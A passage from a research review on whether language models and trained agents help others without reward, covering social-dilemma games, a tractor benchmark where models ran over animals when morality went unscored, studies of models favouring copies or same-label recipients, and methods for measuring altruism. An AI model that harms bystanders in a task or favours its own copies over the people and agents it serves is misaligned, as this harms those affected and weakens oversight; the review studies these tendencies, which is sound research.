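| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Neutral wording alone changed little. In the standard prompt, the group "must" reach the target and the player has no stated goal of their own, so the models may have treated paying a fair share as their task. Concern for the other players can't explain payments that didn't benefit them.

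The payments could even leave the whole group worse off. At a risk of 10 per cent, players who all keep their money have an expected 0.9 × 40 = 36 units each, compared with 20 if they meet the target exactly. Four of the models still paid about an equal share, as they did at high risk. Their behaviour would have looked sensible and public-spirited in the high-risk games alone.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection among the models. Everyone in a game faces the same catastrophe, so a player that pays less than the others always ends up better off than they do. In a population of six agents, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often skipped the last payment. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when the researchers picked models at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5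 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its share. This supports the fourth view's claim that selection can favour contributors, but only under some population structures. The contributors it favoured were also the ones that paid at zero risk.

### The price of sparing an animal

The animals in *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) come closer to being recipients that cannot repay. The study had nine language models bring in a simulated corn harvest, each driving two tractors. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the program paused and had the model choose whether to drive over it, using no extra fuel, or go around it, usually using 2 extra units. The tractors had enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. Hitting a rock used up 10 units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they understood the controls.

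The researchers used two briefings. One said the team would be scored on its crops, teamwork and morality, without defining morality. The other left morality out, and neither mentioned animals. The table shows how often six of the models drove over an animal they met.

| Model | Morality scored | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
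| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The right-hand column more closely tests help without any return, and there the models almost always chose the harvest. In the left-hand column, the researchers promised credit for moral conduct, so sparing an animal could raise a model's score, though the models had to decide for themselves that morality covered animals. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 outright that the treatment of animals counted, both drove over fewer than 1 per cent of them. Mentioning morality made no significant difference to how much corn the models took from a neighbour's field, so they apparently did not take it to cover theft.

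Under the morality briefing, the researchers varied the fuel needed to go around an animal from 1 to 8 units. Sonnet 5 killed 17 per cent of animals when going around took 1 unit and 38.7 per cent when it took 8. A 1 per cent rise in the fuel needed increased the share it killed by about half a per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra also killed more as the fuel needed rose but still spared about 95 per cent at 8 units, and GPT-5 mini hardly changed. The amount of fuel affected the choices of four of the six models examined. This is consistent with a model giving limited weight to the animals' welfare, but a model balancing one scoring criterion against another would behave the same way.

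Other results make concern for the animals a less likely explanation. Some models drove over animals even when they lost nothing by going around. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are worth money. GPT-5.6 Sol also avoided 99 per cent of hay bales, on the grounds that it might damage them. Removing four lines of driving instructions, none of which mentioned animals, cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 39 to 4 per cent.

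### Reasoning and generosity

If models inherit their generosity from human text, more calculation might reduce it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four models with versions that reason at length before answering, running each game 100 times.

| Model without and with reasoning | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma |
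|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% and 42% | 95% and 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47% and 30% | 96% and 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49% and 28% | 3% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 41% and 32% | 100% and 96% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family, though only slightly in Claude's. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models take advantage of others' contributions in public goods games. But in the dictator game, where the recipient can do nothing in return and a purely selfish player would give nothing, the reasoning models gave at least as much as people do on average. DeepSeek-R1 gave away 28 per cent, even though it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. A model's refusal to cooperate in a dilemma is therefore weak evidence that it won't give when it gets nothing in return.

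Newer models show no general effect of reasoning. In Affonso's tests, turning on reasoning changed the cooperation of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by at most 2 percentage points. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected in single-round games with or without reasoning. In HarvestBench, models harmed fewer animals when they reasoned. Given the morality briefing, Haiku 4.5 drove over 4.5 per cent of the animals with reasoning on and 94.3 per cent with it off. Reasoning probably helps a model pursue whatever it takes its goal to be. In Li and Shirado's games that goal was often its own payoff, while in HarvestBench it included acting morally.

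Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.

### Further training and generosity

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers change many things at once. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating it in *Coopshift* by testing seven model families at three stages: after learning to predict text, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in several social dilemmas.

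Later versions of the models cooperated less in long games, particularly when they could see more past rounds. Showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the original models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the final stage. Most of the change therefore appeared before any reinforcement learning.

The original models cooperated more, but not necessarily out of generosity. In a donation game, they gave about 54 per cent of the time whether the total benefit to others was 2.4 times what they gave up or only 1.1 times. Giving at about the same rate regardless of the benefit looks more like random choice than concern for the recipients.

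The last stage of training had no consistent effect on single decisions, where nobody could repay. It raised contributions in a public goods game by about 9 percentage points but lowered giving in the donation game by about 2. Liu and colleagues also showed models a record of past play and told them either that this was the final round or that another would almost certainly follow. In the donation game, the models gave 61 per cent of the time when told the round was final and 64 per cent when told to expect another. They were evidently not giving mainly to be repaid, although they may have been responding to the past record out of habit.

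The stronger evidence that reinforcement learning reduces cooperation comes from training on social dilemmas themselves. Piche and colleagues found that models became greedy when each trained on its own reward. They also tried Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the update to account for how an action affects the partner. The term favours helping the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and harming the partner when the agent has done worse. Models trained this way cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners.

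This method does little to make an agent help a recipient that cannot affect how well the agent does. An agent does better than expected about as much as it does worse, so training should push it towards helping such a recipient about as much as against. Neither of Piche's training methods therefore steadily encourages helping these recipients, and neither experiment tested how the trained models would treat them.

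### Cooperation carried into a new game

A model trained to cooperate in one game might also cooperate in situations where doing so no longer benefits it. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B on examples from a team version of the prisoner's dilemma, written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. They kept only examples in which the player cooperated and justified this by everyone's welfare, and discarded any that reasoned about retaliation.

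They then placed 100 copies of the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents must trade to get enough sugar and spice to survive. They prompted every agent to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for untrained agents, and 85 per cent of the trained agents avoided starvation, compared with 13 per cent of the untrained ones.

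Cooperative training thus carried over to a very different game, even when instructions conflicted with it. But the agents were trained by supervised learning on chosen examples, without self-play or reinforcement learning. Trade also benefits both sides, so the agents were not helping anyone who had nothing to offer. Hsing and colleagues report that the trained agents' ratings of their own moral outlook became more cooperative, but by only 0.046 on a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism).

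### Which predictions survive

Language models sometimes keep helping when it no longer benefits them, contrary to the simplest selfish prediction. DeepSeek-R1's gifts and Fable 5's choices in Malenfant's fixed-partner game both left the model worse off. These results don't refute the sceptics' claim about self-play, because sceptics can attribute the generosity to human text and helpfulness training. As the second view holds, the right incentives can make models cooperate even when they are instructed to be selfish, but the animals in HarvestBench fared badly once moral conduct earned no credit.

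The models treated animals well once that treatment counted towards the score, which gives the third view some support. But a score described in a prompt is an instruction, and the models had not trained on it, so this doesn't show what a welfare term in a training reward would produce. The preference for farm animals resembles the limited circle of concern that the fourth view predicts, although selection among agents didn't produce it. These experiments don't test the fifth view's central prediction, that help can outlast the reward for it, because none of them trained a model to help and then removed the reward.

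Agents trained from scratch would provide cleaner evidence, but each existing experiment with them lacks something essential. Weis's agents stopped cooperating with partners that did not reciprocate, but those partners could still affect the agents' scores. In Baker's Oasis, the excluded third agent was a rival for scarce food. Franzmeyer's helpers assisted an agent that gave them nothing in return, but helping required no sacrifice and training still rewarded them for it.

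The missing experiment would train agents by self-play in a world where helping raises the helper's own reward, either because others help back or because reward is shared. It would then give them chances to help a recipient who cannot affect their rewards, when doing so lowers their own reward. Some copies of the agents would stop learning at that point, and others would keep learning from their own reward alone. The first group would show how far the learned tendency to help extends to such recipients, and the second would show how long it lasts when helping only reduces the helper's reward.

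## Whether help is given for the other agent's sake

An agent that keeps helping when it gains nothing may still not be helping for the recipient's sake. It might be following its instructions, answering a request or copying what people do. The most detailed evidence comes from the study by Cassel and colleagues of how language models treat one another. They define welfare regard, which is close to care, as a tendency to take account of the good or harm an agent may do to others that may have welfare, for those others' own sake and whether or not they are useful. They state that they measured only apparent regard, meaning behaviour that welfare regard would produce but other motives could produce too. All the models were trained assistants, so the study can show why models give such help but not whether self-play would lead them to give it.

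### Seven simulated workplaces

Cassel and colleagues tested five models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3) in seven settings. In one, the model was a manager supervising a coding agent that an automated reviewer was insulting. In three, it was a coworker holding computing time or money that another agent needed. In another, it was a peer sharing a forum with an agent that was failing at a mathematical proof. In the sixth, it was a researcher that had to build experiments that might distress their subject, such as giving another model an impossible task. In the last, it was a monitor reviewing a conversation in which one agent abused another. The models had no instructions to protect the other agent.

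| Role and measure | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Manager: comforted the insulted agent | Claude, 69% | Grok, 1% |
| Coworker: share of its own queued jobs given up | Grok, 34% | Gemini, 16% |
| Coworker: gave away software-testing capacity | Kimi, 98% | Claude, 36% |
| Coworker: gave up a purchase to fund the other agent's list | Claude, 26% | GPT, 3% |
| Peer: comforted or praised the struggling agent | Kimi, 30% | Grok, 0% |
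| Peer: offered practical help | Gemini, 29% | Grok, 0% |
| Researcher: voiced concern about the subject's treatment | Claude, 45% | Gemini, almost never |
| Monitor: intervened against the abuse | Grok, 97% | GPT, 24% |

Claude showed apparent regard 38 per cent of the time, averaged over nine such measures, and the other models 27 to 32 per cent. But the ranking changed a lot from measure to measure. Grok almost never comforted anyone, yet it gave up the most jobs and intervened most often against abuse. If the models differed only in how much concern they had for others, the ranking should be more consistent. Some low scores also reflect a breakdown rather than a choice. On the forum, Grok got stuck in a loop of announcing that it was idle, and 88 per cent of its messages were exact duplicates.

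Comfort is weak evidence of concern because it takes little effort. In 91 per cent of the sessions in which a manager comforted the insulted agent, the manager also told the agent to ignore the remarks, which would help get the software finished whether or not the manager cared about the agent. Managers could also have filed a public complaint about the reviewer, but they did so in only 4.4 per cent of sessions, even though the project succeeded every time they did.

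Giving up resources is better evidence of concern, but the models seldom did it without being asked. When Grok was the agent waiting in the computing queue, it asked for space in 23 per cent of sessions, while the other models asked in at least 86 per cent. Coworkers gave up about 10 per cent of their jobs when Grok was waiting and 21 to 28 per cent when another model was. A coworker concerned about Grok could have checked the queue, seen that its jobs were stuck, and helped without a request. The pattern fits a habit of answering requests at least as well as it fits concern for the other agent.

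### Distress, price and size

An agent that cares about another should respond to how that agent is doing. In one test, Claude had about 12 minutes left to finish its own task when an agent working on a proof sent it a message. Replying would use time Claude needed for its own work. The researchers wrote five versions of the message and ran each 150 times. A separate model rated how distressed each version sounded, from 0 to 3.

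| What the message said | Distress rating | Claude replied |
|---|---|---|
| Making steady progress | 1 | 1.3% |
| Slower than hoped, but has a path | 1 | 0% |
| Not clicking after a long while, now regrouping | 2 | 0.7% |
| Stuck for hours, frustrated, doubts it can finish | 2 | 94.7% |
| Completely stuck, exhausted and demoralised | 3 | 100% |

Cassel and colleagues regard responsiveness to distress as central to welfare regard. But nearly all of the change came between the third and fourth messages, which the separate model rated as equally distressed. The sender was still trying a new approach in the third message, but by the fourth it doubted that any would work. Claude may therefore have responded to the need for technical help rather than to the distress. Both a caring agent and an assistant rewarded in training for solving problems would do that.

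An agent that cares about another should also stop helping when it would have to give up too much. Claude, acting as a monitor, was told how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened. In three of the six conversations tested, it always intervened when the number was 0 or 1, but only 48 per cent of the time when it was 30 and 18 per cent when it was 200. In the other three, it intervened at least 80 per cent of the time whatever the number.

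We would expect an even split at 30 from a monitor that cared equally about every agent and thought that about one in thirty unreviewed conversations contained similar abuse. But a monitor that cared only about doing its job well might strike the same balance between stopping abuse and clearing the queue. The test also doesn't show how much of its own work Claude would sacrifice, because the loss fell on other conversations and not on Claude.

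Claude also voiced concern more often when the model it was asked to experiment on was larger. The researchers named 66 models as the subject, ranging from 0.27 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and gave Claude no information about size beyond the model's name. The rank correlation between a subject's size and how often Claude voiced concern was 0.86, where 1 would mean that concern always rose with size. Once the researchers took size into account, a subject's score on a knowledge test did not help predict Claude's concern. In one session, Claude reasoned that lying to a model with half a billion parameters was not a meaningful ethical issue. If larger models are more likely to have welfare, an agent that cares about welfare should worry more about them. However, Claude might also have learned from human writing that people take large models more seriously.

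### The same recipient under another name

The purchasing test provides the clearest evidence against a simple concern for the recipient. Two agents bought supplies for one department. Claude held the entire budget, which was just enough for its own six items, while the other agent had a list of cheaper items and no money. Claude could pay for everything on that list by giving up one of its own items.

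Cassel and colleagues separately varied which model the recipient was and which model Claude was told the recipient was. The recipient always saw its own true name, so a false label could not change how it asked for money. The table shows how often Claude gave money over 80 sessions for each combination.

| Actual recipient | Labelled as Claude | Labelled as GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
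| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

Claude gave to a GPT model labelled as Claude in 51 per cent of sessions, but to a Claude model labelled as GPT in only 15 per cent. Across both recipients, labelling the model as Claude rather than GPT raised giving from 21 to 55 per cent of sessions. Whether the recipient was actually Claude or GPT made no detectable difference (37 per cent for Claude and 39 per cent for GPT).

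The reasons Claude gave do not account for the difference. Claude usually justified a gift to an agent labeled Claude as the efficient use of the money, but usually said it kept the money from an agent labeled as another model because it needed to focus on its own task. The prices and shopping lists were the same under both labels, so a gift was equally efficient. Claude also rated the two models as equally capable, at about 75 out of 100.

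An agent that responds to labels may still care about others. A father may feed the wrong child out of real love if he is mistaken about which one is his. Claude could care about particular recipients and rely on labels to identify them. But the experiment does show that Claude's giving didn't depend only on what the recipient stood to gain, because the giving more than doubled while that gain stayed the same.

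The description of Claude's role had an even larger effect. In the software-testing setting, Claude almost always gave when the prompt made it a steward responsible for every agent's results, and almost never when the prompt made it responsible for its own service. People's obligations also change with their roles. A nurse, for example, owes more to patients than to strangers. But the steward prompt also told Claude that allocating capacity was part of its job, so Claude may have given because it was following instructions.

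A single sentence from the user had a similar effect on Claude in the researcher role. When asked to build a test of emotional instability, Claude voiced concern about the subject in 38 per cent of cases if the user gave no reason for the work, and in 98 per cent if the user said that the subject's states might matter for its welfare. Cassel and colleagues conclude from the effects of labels and framing that Claude's regard for others may not be deeply internalised.

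Besides trained helpfulness and an aversion to anything resembling harm, they suggest that the models might be avoiding distressed-sounding text, imitating human norms, assuming that the agents share a goal, or identifying with a collective. Each of these fits part of the evidence. Imitating human norms would explain why Claude sometimes wrote a message telling experimental subjects afterwards that their task had been impossible, as psychologists do with human volunteers. Assuming a shared goal fits the purchasing test, where both agents worked for the same department. Avoiding distressed-sounding text could explain the replies on the forum, but not gifts of money to an agent that supported its request with arithmetic.

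### Cooperation with copies

Models might favour similar models out of self-interest, because a player that cooperates can expect a partner that reasons the same way to cooperate too. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of such cooperation in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, for machine-learning agents that interact only once. In their setup, each agent sees a number that measures how much the two agents' policies differ, and can base its choice on that number.

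*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on nine language models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator 0. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and gave the similarity between the two players' decision-making, from 0 to 100 per cent. Suppose a model thinks that its partner will match its choice with probability b and will otherwise defect. It then expects 2b points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating maximises its own expected points when b exceeds 0.5, even if it gives no weight to its partner's points.

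Six of the models behaved roughly this way. They always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 mini, which always defected, GPT-4o, which mixed its choices at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cooperation peaked at 70 per cent when the stated similarity was 80 and then fell to zero. The models' own gain was a major consideration in their written reasoning at every level, and the argument that similar players will choose alike became more common as similarity rose. Concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. Cassel and colleagues compare this result with their own finding of bias, but these models could cooperate with near-copies without any regard for them.

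But self-interested calculation doesn't explain everything the models did. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how a partner will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that the score was meaningless, yet when it reached 100, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Kundu and colleagues compare this to people being more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

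Telling a model that it is playing against itself has less consistent effects. *The AI in the Mirror* used a game in which each player received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and could put any of them into a shared pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so in a two-player game each contributed point left the giver 0.2 points worse off and the other player 0.8 better off. In the first two studies, the researchers lied about the opponent, for instance by telling GPT-4o that it was playing GPT-4o when it was playing Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how this changed average contributions per round, compared with telling the model only that its opponent was another AI agent.

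| Model | Both told to favour the common good, study 1 | Both told to be selfish, study 1 | Common good, study 2 | Selfish, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

One sentence in the paper says the selfish pairs in the first study contributed less when told they were playing against themselves, but the results table and the conclusion both show that they contributed more. The second study reworded the prompts, no longer asked for reasoning, and stopped reminding the models who their opponent was. The large increases among selfish players then mostly disappeared, and two reversed.

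Only the third study used real copies, in groups of four. Sonnet 4 players told to favour the common good contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew they faced themselves. In the first study, the same information had slightly lowered contributions. If the models consistently cared about their copies, they should have contributed more in all these conditions. The researchers suspect that the models' beliefs about each other's abilities mattered, since some wrote that both players could reason equally well. Such beliefs can make a model more confident of cooperation or more wary of a clever opponent.

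### Care, trust and an enlarged self

Claude showed apparent regard for models of its own family 48 per cent of the time and for others 36 per cent. The purchasing test can illustrate why this gap is hard to interpret. Suppose that Claude gives up one item so that the other agent can buy eight. Let w be Claude's welfare weight on the other agent, with every item counting as one unit, and t the probability that the other agent spends the money as promised. Giving is worthwhile if

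8wt > 1

A Claude might help another Claude but not GPT for any of three reasons, and an observer who saw only the gifts could not tell which applied. First, it might care equally about both but trust GPT less. If the weight w is 0.2 for every recipient, it helps only when its trust t exceeds 0.625, so it would help a Claude it trusts at 0.9 but not a GPT it trusts at 0.5. Second, it might trust both at 0.9 but care half as much about GPT (w = 0.1). Third, it might regard the other Claude as itself, in which case it might count that agent's purchases fully as its own (w = 1) and give GPT's no weight.

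Summaries of Claude's reasoning contain traces of all but the second. Cassel and colleagues repeated the purchasing test with 40 pairs of Claudes, and Claude gave to the recipient in 26 sessions. In 10 sessions, it said the recipient's identity had influenced its decision, because copies had no real reason to compete or because it could trust a copy. In the software-testing setting, one Claude reasoned that "both parties are effectively me". Another rejected that argument, saying that appeals to being the same model wear away the boundaries between roles. Claude often didn't mention identity, so these statements show some possible motives but not how common each one is.

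Helping an agent that one regards as oneself is closer to prudence than to altruism. Saving for retirement, for example, is prudent rather than altruistic, even though it benefits an older self with different needs. Cassel and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI agents that gave up their scores in July 2026 may similarly have treated the whole swarm as themselves.

Training can change where a model draws the boundary between itself and others. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with different things. Before this training, they judged an identical deployment to be themselves in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. The figure rose to 70 per cent for models trained to identify with their weights, 80 per cent for those trained to identify with a goal and 83 per cent for those trained to identify with their preferences. It was zero for models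 that identified with a single running instance. Models with the broader self-concepts also approved more often of an identical substitute and less often of an unrelated one. A broader self-concept can therefore lead a model to favour its copies without any new concern for others.

The helper's idea of itself does not determine whose welfare its help affects. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two systems can realise the same functional self and still be separate candidates for having welfare. On that view, a Claude that gives money to "itself" may be benefiting someone else, even though its motive is self-regarding. It might instead care about its copies as separate individuals and favour them for the same reason people favour their relatives.

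The difference matters most for agents that the helper doesn't identify with. Concern for others' welfare could extend to any agent that has welfare, but an agent that helps copies only because it sees them as part of itself has no such reason to help an outsider, however badly off. The evidence that models limit their help in this way is mixed. Grok treated other Groks worse than it treated other models, and Claude's preference for its own label almost disappeared when Cassel and colleagues repeated the monitoring test. Claude also gave money to recipients labelled as GPT in a fifth of the purchasing sessions, which identification with copies cannot explain.

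## How to test whether an agent values another's welfare

An agent could help another for many reasons, and those reasons differ in when they would lead it to stop. An experimenter can therefore change one condition at a time, such as how much the agent gives up to help, whether the recipient can return the help, or what the recipient needs, and see when the agent stops helping.

### The price an agent will pay

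When an agent loses c points by helping, the recipient gains b points, and helping brings no other reward, an agent that gives the recipient's points a weight of w relative to its own helps only if wb is at least c. So if it helps, w is at least c/b. The experimenter can narrow this estimate by raising c until the agent refuses. For example, if the recipient would gain 4 points, and the agent helps whenever it would lose 1 point or less but refuses when it would lose 1.25, w is between 0.25 and about 0.31. Trained policies are usually probabilistic, so in practice the experimenter would look for the value of c at which the agent helps half the time.

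An agent that gives no weight to others' welfare could make the same choices as one that does, if it expected a repayment worth 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.8, an even chance of getting back 2.5 points in the next round is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 1 point. Testing both agents with a recipient that cannot respond tells them apart, because neither can expect repayment. The table gives the most points that each of four agents would give up to help the recipient.

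| Agent | Recipient can repay and gains 4 | Recipient cannot repay and gains 4 | Recipient cannot repay and gains 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare weight of 0.25, expects nothing back | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No welfare weight, expects back 25% of the recipient's gain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Welfare weight of 0.1, expects back 15% of the recipient's gain | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Habit of paying up to 1 point | 1 | 1 | 1 |

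All four agents behave the same way while the recipient can repay. Doubling the recipient's benefit then distinguishes an agent that gives out of habit from one that values the recipient's welfare, although a habitual giver could also respond to the larger benefit if training had rewarded large gifts more than small ones.

Psychologists use the dictator game with people for the same reason. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) calls it the prototypical measure of altruism and reviews versions that vary the ratio of cost to benefit. According to *To know or not to know?* (2015), almost everyone who gives in the dictator game also cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, but some who cooperate give nothing in the dictator game.

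The experimenter should also offer the agent points for doing harm. An agent that turns down 1 point for taking 4 from a neighbour reveals a weight of at least 0.25, as does one that gives up 1 point to give a neighbour 4. An agent that gives up points to harm its neighbour has a negative weight, which a two-player zero-sum game cannot reveal. It is also worth testing whether the agent helps when it loses no points by doing so, because a preference may be too weak to make it give up any.

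Most simulated worlds have no such list of trade-offs, but *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides a substitute. The researchers trained each agent to maximize its own reward, then made the agents exchange a growing share of their rewards until the group did as well as it could. In one seven-player game, the group collected an average of 208 points when each agent gave another's reward a fifth of the weight it gave its own, 295 at a third and 540 at two-fifths. Larger shares brought no improvement. If agents with unknown motives cooperated fully in that game, they would be acting as if they had a welfare weight of about 0.4 or more, provided that nothing else, such as fear of punishment, gave them a selfish reason to cooperate.

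### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can learn to cooperate in ways that work only with one another. Melting Pot, a collection of games from DeepMind, tests them with agents they haven't trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 games.

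Researchers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like. Evaluators then mix these agents with others they have never met, such as one that cleans the river in Cleanup only while others are cleaning. In resident mode the tested agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority and may have to adapt to the others' conventions. The score is the tested agents' own average return. A score of 0 usually matches the return of an agent that moves at random, and 1 matches that of an agent trained on that scenario.

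Agapiou and colleagues found that agents trained on their own reward generally scored higher than agents trained on a shared reward. But in Cleanup, only the agents trained on a shared reward did significantly better than random. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent, unfamiliar agents.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 unseen scenarios in four games. Eight teams beat the best existing method. The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game and no learning. Agents from high-scoring teams often left the strangers in their games with low returns, and in one recorded episode two tested agents killed the only stranger and then shared the territory peacefully.

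A high score therefore does not show concern for others, or even a talent for cooperation. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated how well each entry did in scenarios that called for a skill such as reciprocity or forgiveness, and in scenarios that called for none. The top entries stood out when no such skill was needed, while some lower-scoring ones seemed better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Even these estimates measure only skill at earning reward in social situations, since Tešić and colleagues inferred them from the tested agents' own returns.

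Agapiou and colleagues suggest recording the strangers' returns as a secondary measure. To test for concern, an experimenter could compare those returns with what the strangers earn alongside an indifferent agent, and check how much of its own return the tested agent gave up to raise theirs.

### Separating an agent's interests from its altruism

An observer may know neither what an agent wants for itself nor how much it values others' welfare. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, but different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a chef keeps passing onions to a colleague. The chef might get 1 point from the act of passing each onion. Alternatively, the chef might get nothing from the act itself, but the colleague gets 2 points and the chef values the colleague's reward at half its value. Either way, each pass is worth 1 point to the chef. Pairing the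 chef with a colleague who has no use for onions separates the two explanations, because passing is still worth 1 point under the first but nothing under the second.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into a general method. They assume that each agent acts to raise

own reward + λ × (average reward of the others in its group)

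where λ is its level of altruism. With two players, λ is the welfare weight. They proved that one agent more than the game has places for can be enough to recover every agent's λ exactly, and its own rewards up to a constant. Each agent must appear in two groups whose members behave differently enough. The proof also assumes a particular kind of equilibrium, in which agents choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. Their practical method assumes only that agents act nearly as well as they could.

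They tested the method in randomly generated three-player games. The error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with recordings of four different groups and 0.352 with the same number of recordings from a single group, on a scale where random guessing gives an error of 1. They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked at a time, and used the inferred interests to build an AI partner with any chosen level of altruism. The more altruistic they made this partner, the better its colleague did. When they used interests inferred by an older method, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the colleague and sometimes made it worse off.

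The method assumes that agents know one another's interests and that each is equally altruistic towards all the others. The second assumption rules out reciprocity, loyalty to relatives and the favouritism that Claude showed towards recipients labelled as Claude. If an agent helps to be repaid, and the recorded description of the game leaves out past favours, the method might count expected repayment as altruism. Even a correct λ does not show whether the agent helps out of habit or care, so the experimenter still has to change the situation and see whether the help continues.

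### What each view predicts

The table compares the five views across five changes of situation. In each case, the agent has already learned to help, and helping now lowers its own reward.

| View | Known last round | Powerless recipient | Unobserved help | Switch from shared to individual reward | Recipient's real interest differs from the trained proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-reward training leaves no room for care | Stops | Stops once training includes such recipients | Stops | Training removes the help | Serves whichever pays the helper |
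| Self-interest and the right partners are enough | Stops, perhaps some rounds early | Stops, unless the agent expects repayment by mistake | Stops if the agent can tell that nobody will know | Lasts only among partners that reciprocate | Serves the real interest if the recipient can reward that |
| Others' welfare must be in the reward | Continues up to the price set by the welfare weight | Continues for those the reward covered | Continues | Fades without the welfare term | Serves the proxy |
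| Selection can produce social motives | Continues if the evolved motive is strong enough | Continues for recipients like those in the agent's past | Continues, unless the motive is to look good | Continues while the evolved reward stays in place | Serves the cues that selection relied on |
| Agents can learn to care apart from reward | Can continue | Can continue | Can continue | Outlasts the switch, then fades slowly if it lowers reward | Can serve the real interest, if varied training taught the agent to track it |

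The two views at the top predict the same results for most of these tests because both explain help by the helper's own return. They differ on how reliably the right partners can sustain help in ordinary rounds, a question that experiments on training partners already address.

Testing whether an agent still helps in the last round works only if the agent knows that the round is the last. Baker notes that a learner trained against tit-for-tat in a game of fixed length cooperates until the final step. But Baker's own agents could see which step they had reached but not when the game would end, so their cooperation in ten-round tests is weak evidence of how they would treat a partner they knew they would never meet again. An experimenter could check whether an agent knows the end is near by giving it seeds that take several steps to grow. If it stops planting near the end but keeps helping,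 it probably knows that the game is about to end, so ignorance of the ending doesn't explain its help.

Anonymity can reduce help by disrupting coordination as well as by removing the reward for looking good. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, found that groups of people cooperated in Cleanup when they could identify one another and failed to when they were anonymous. Simulated agents with a built-in concern for reputation showed the same difference. But the identifiable groups also took turns at cleaning. Turn-taking is hard to arrange when players are largely indistinguishable, which is how *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes them in the anonymous condition. Hiding one act by one agent, while the rest of the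 group carries on as usual, would avoid disrupting coordination.

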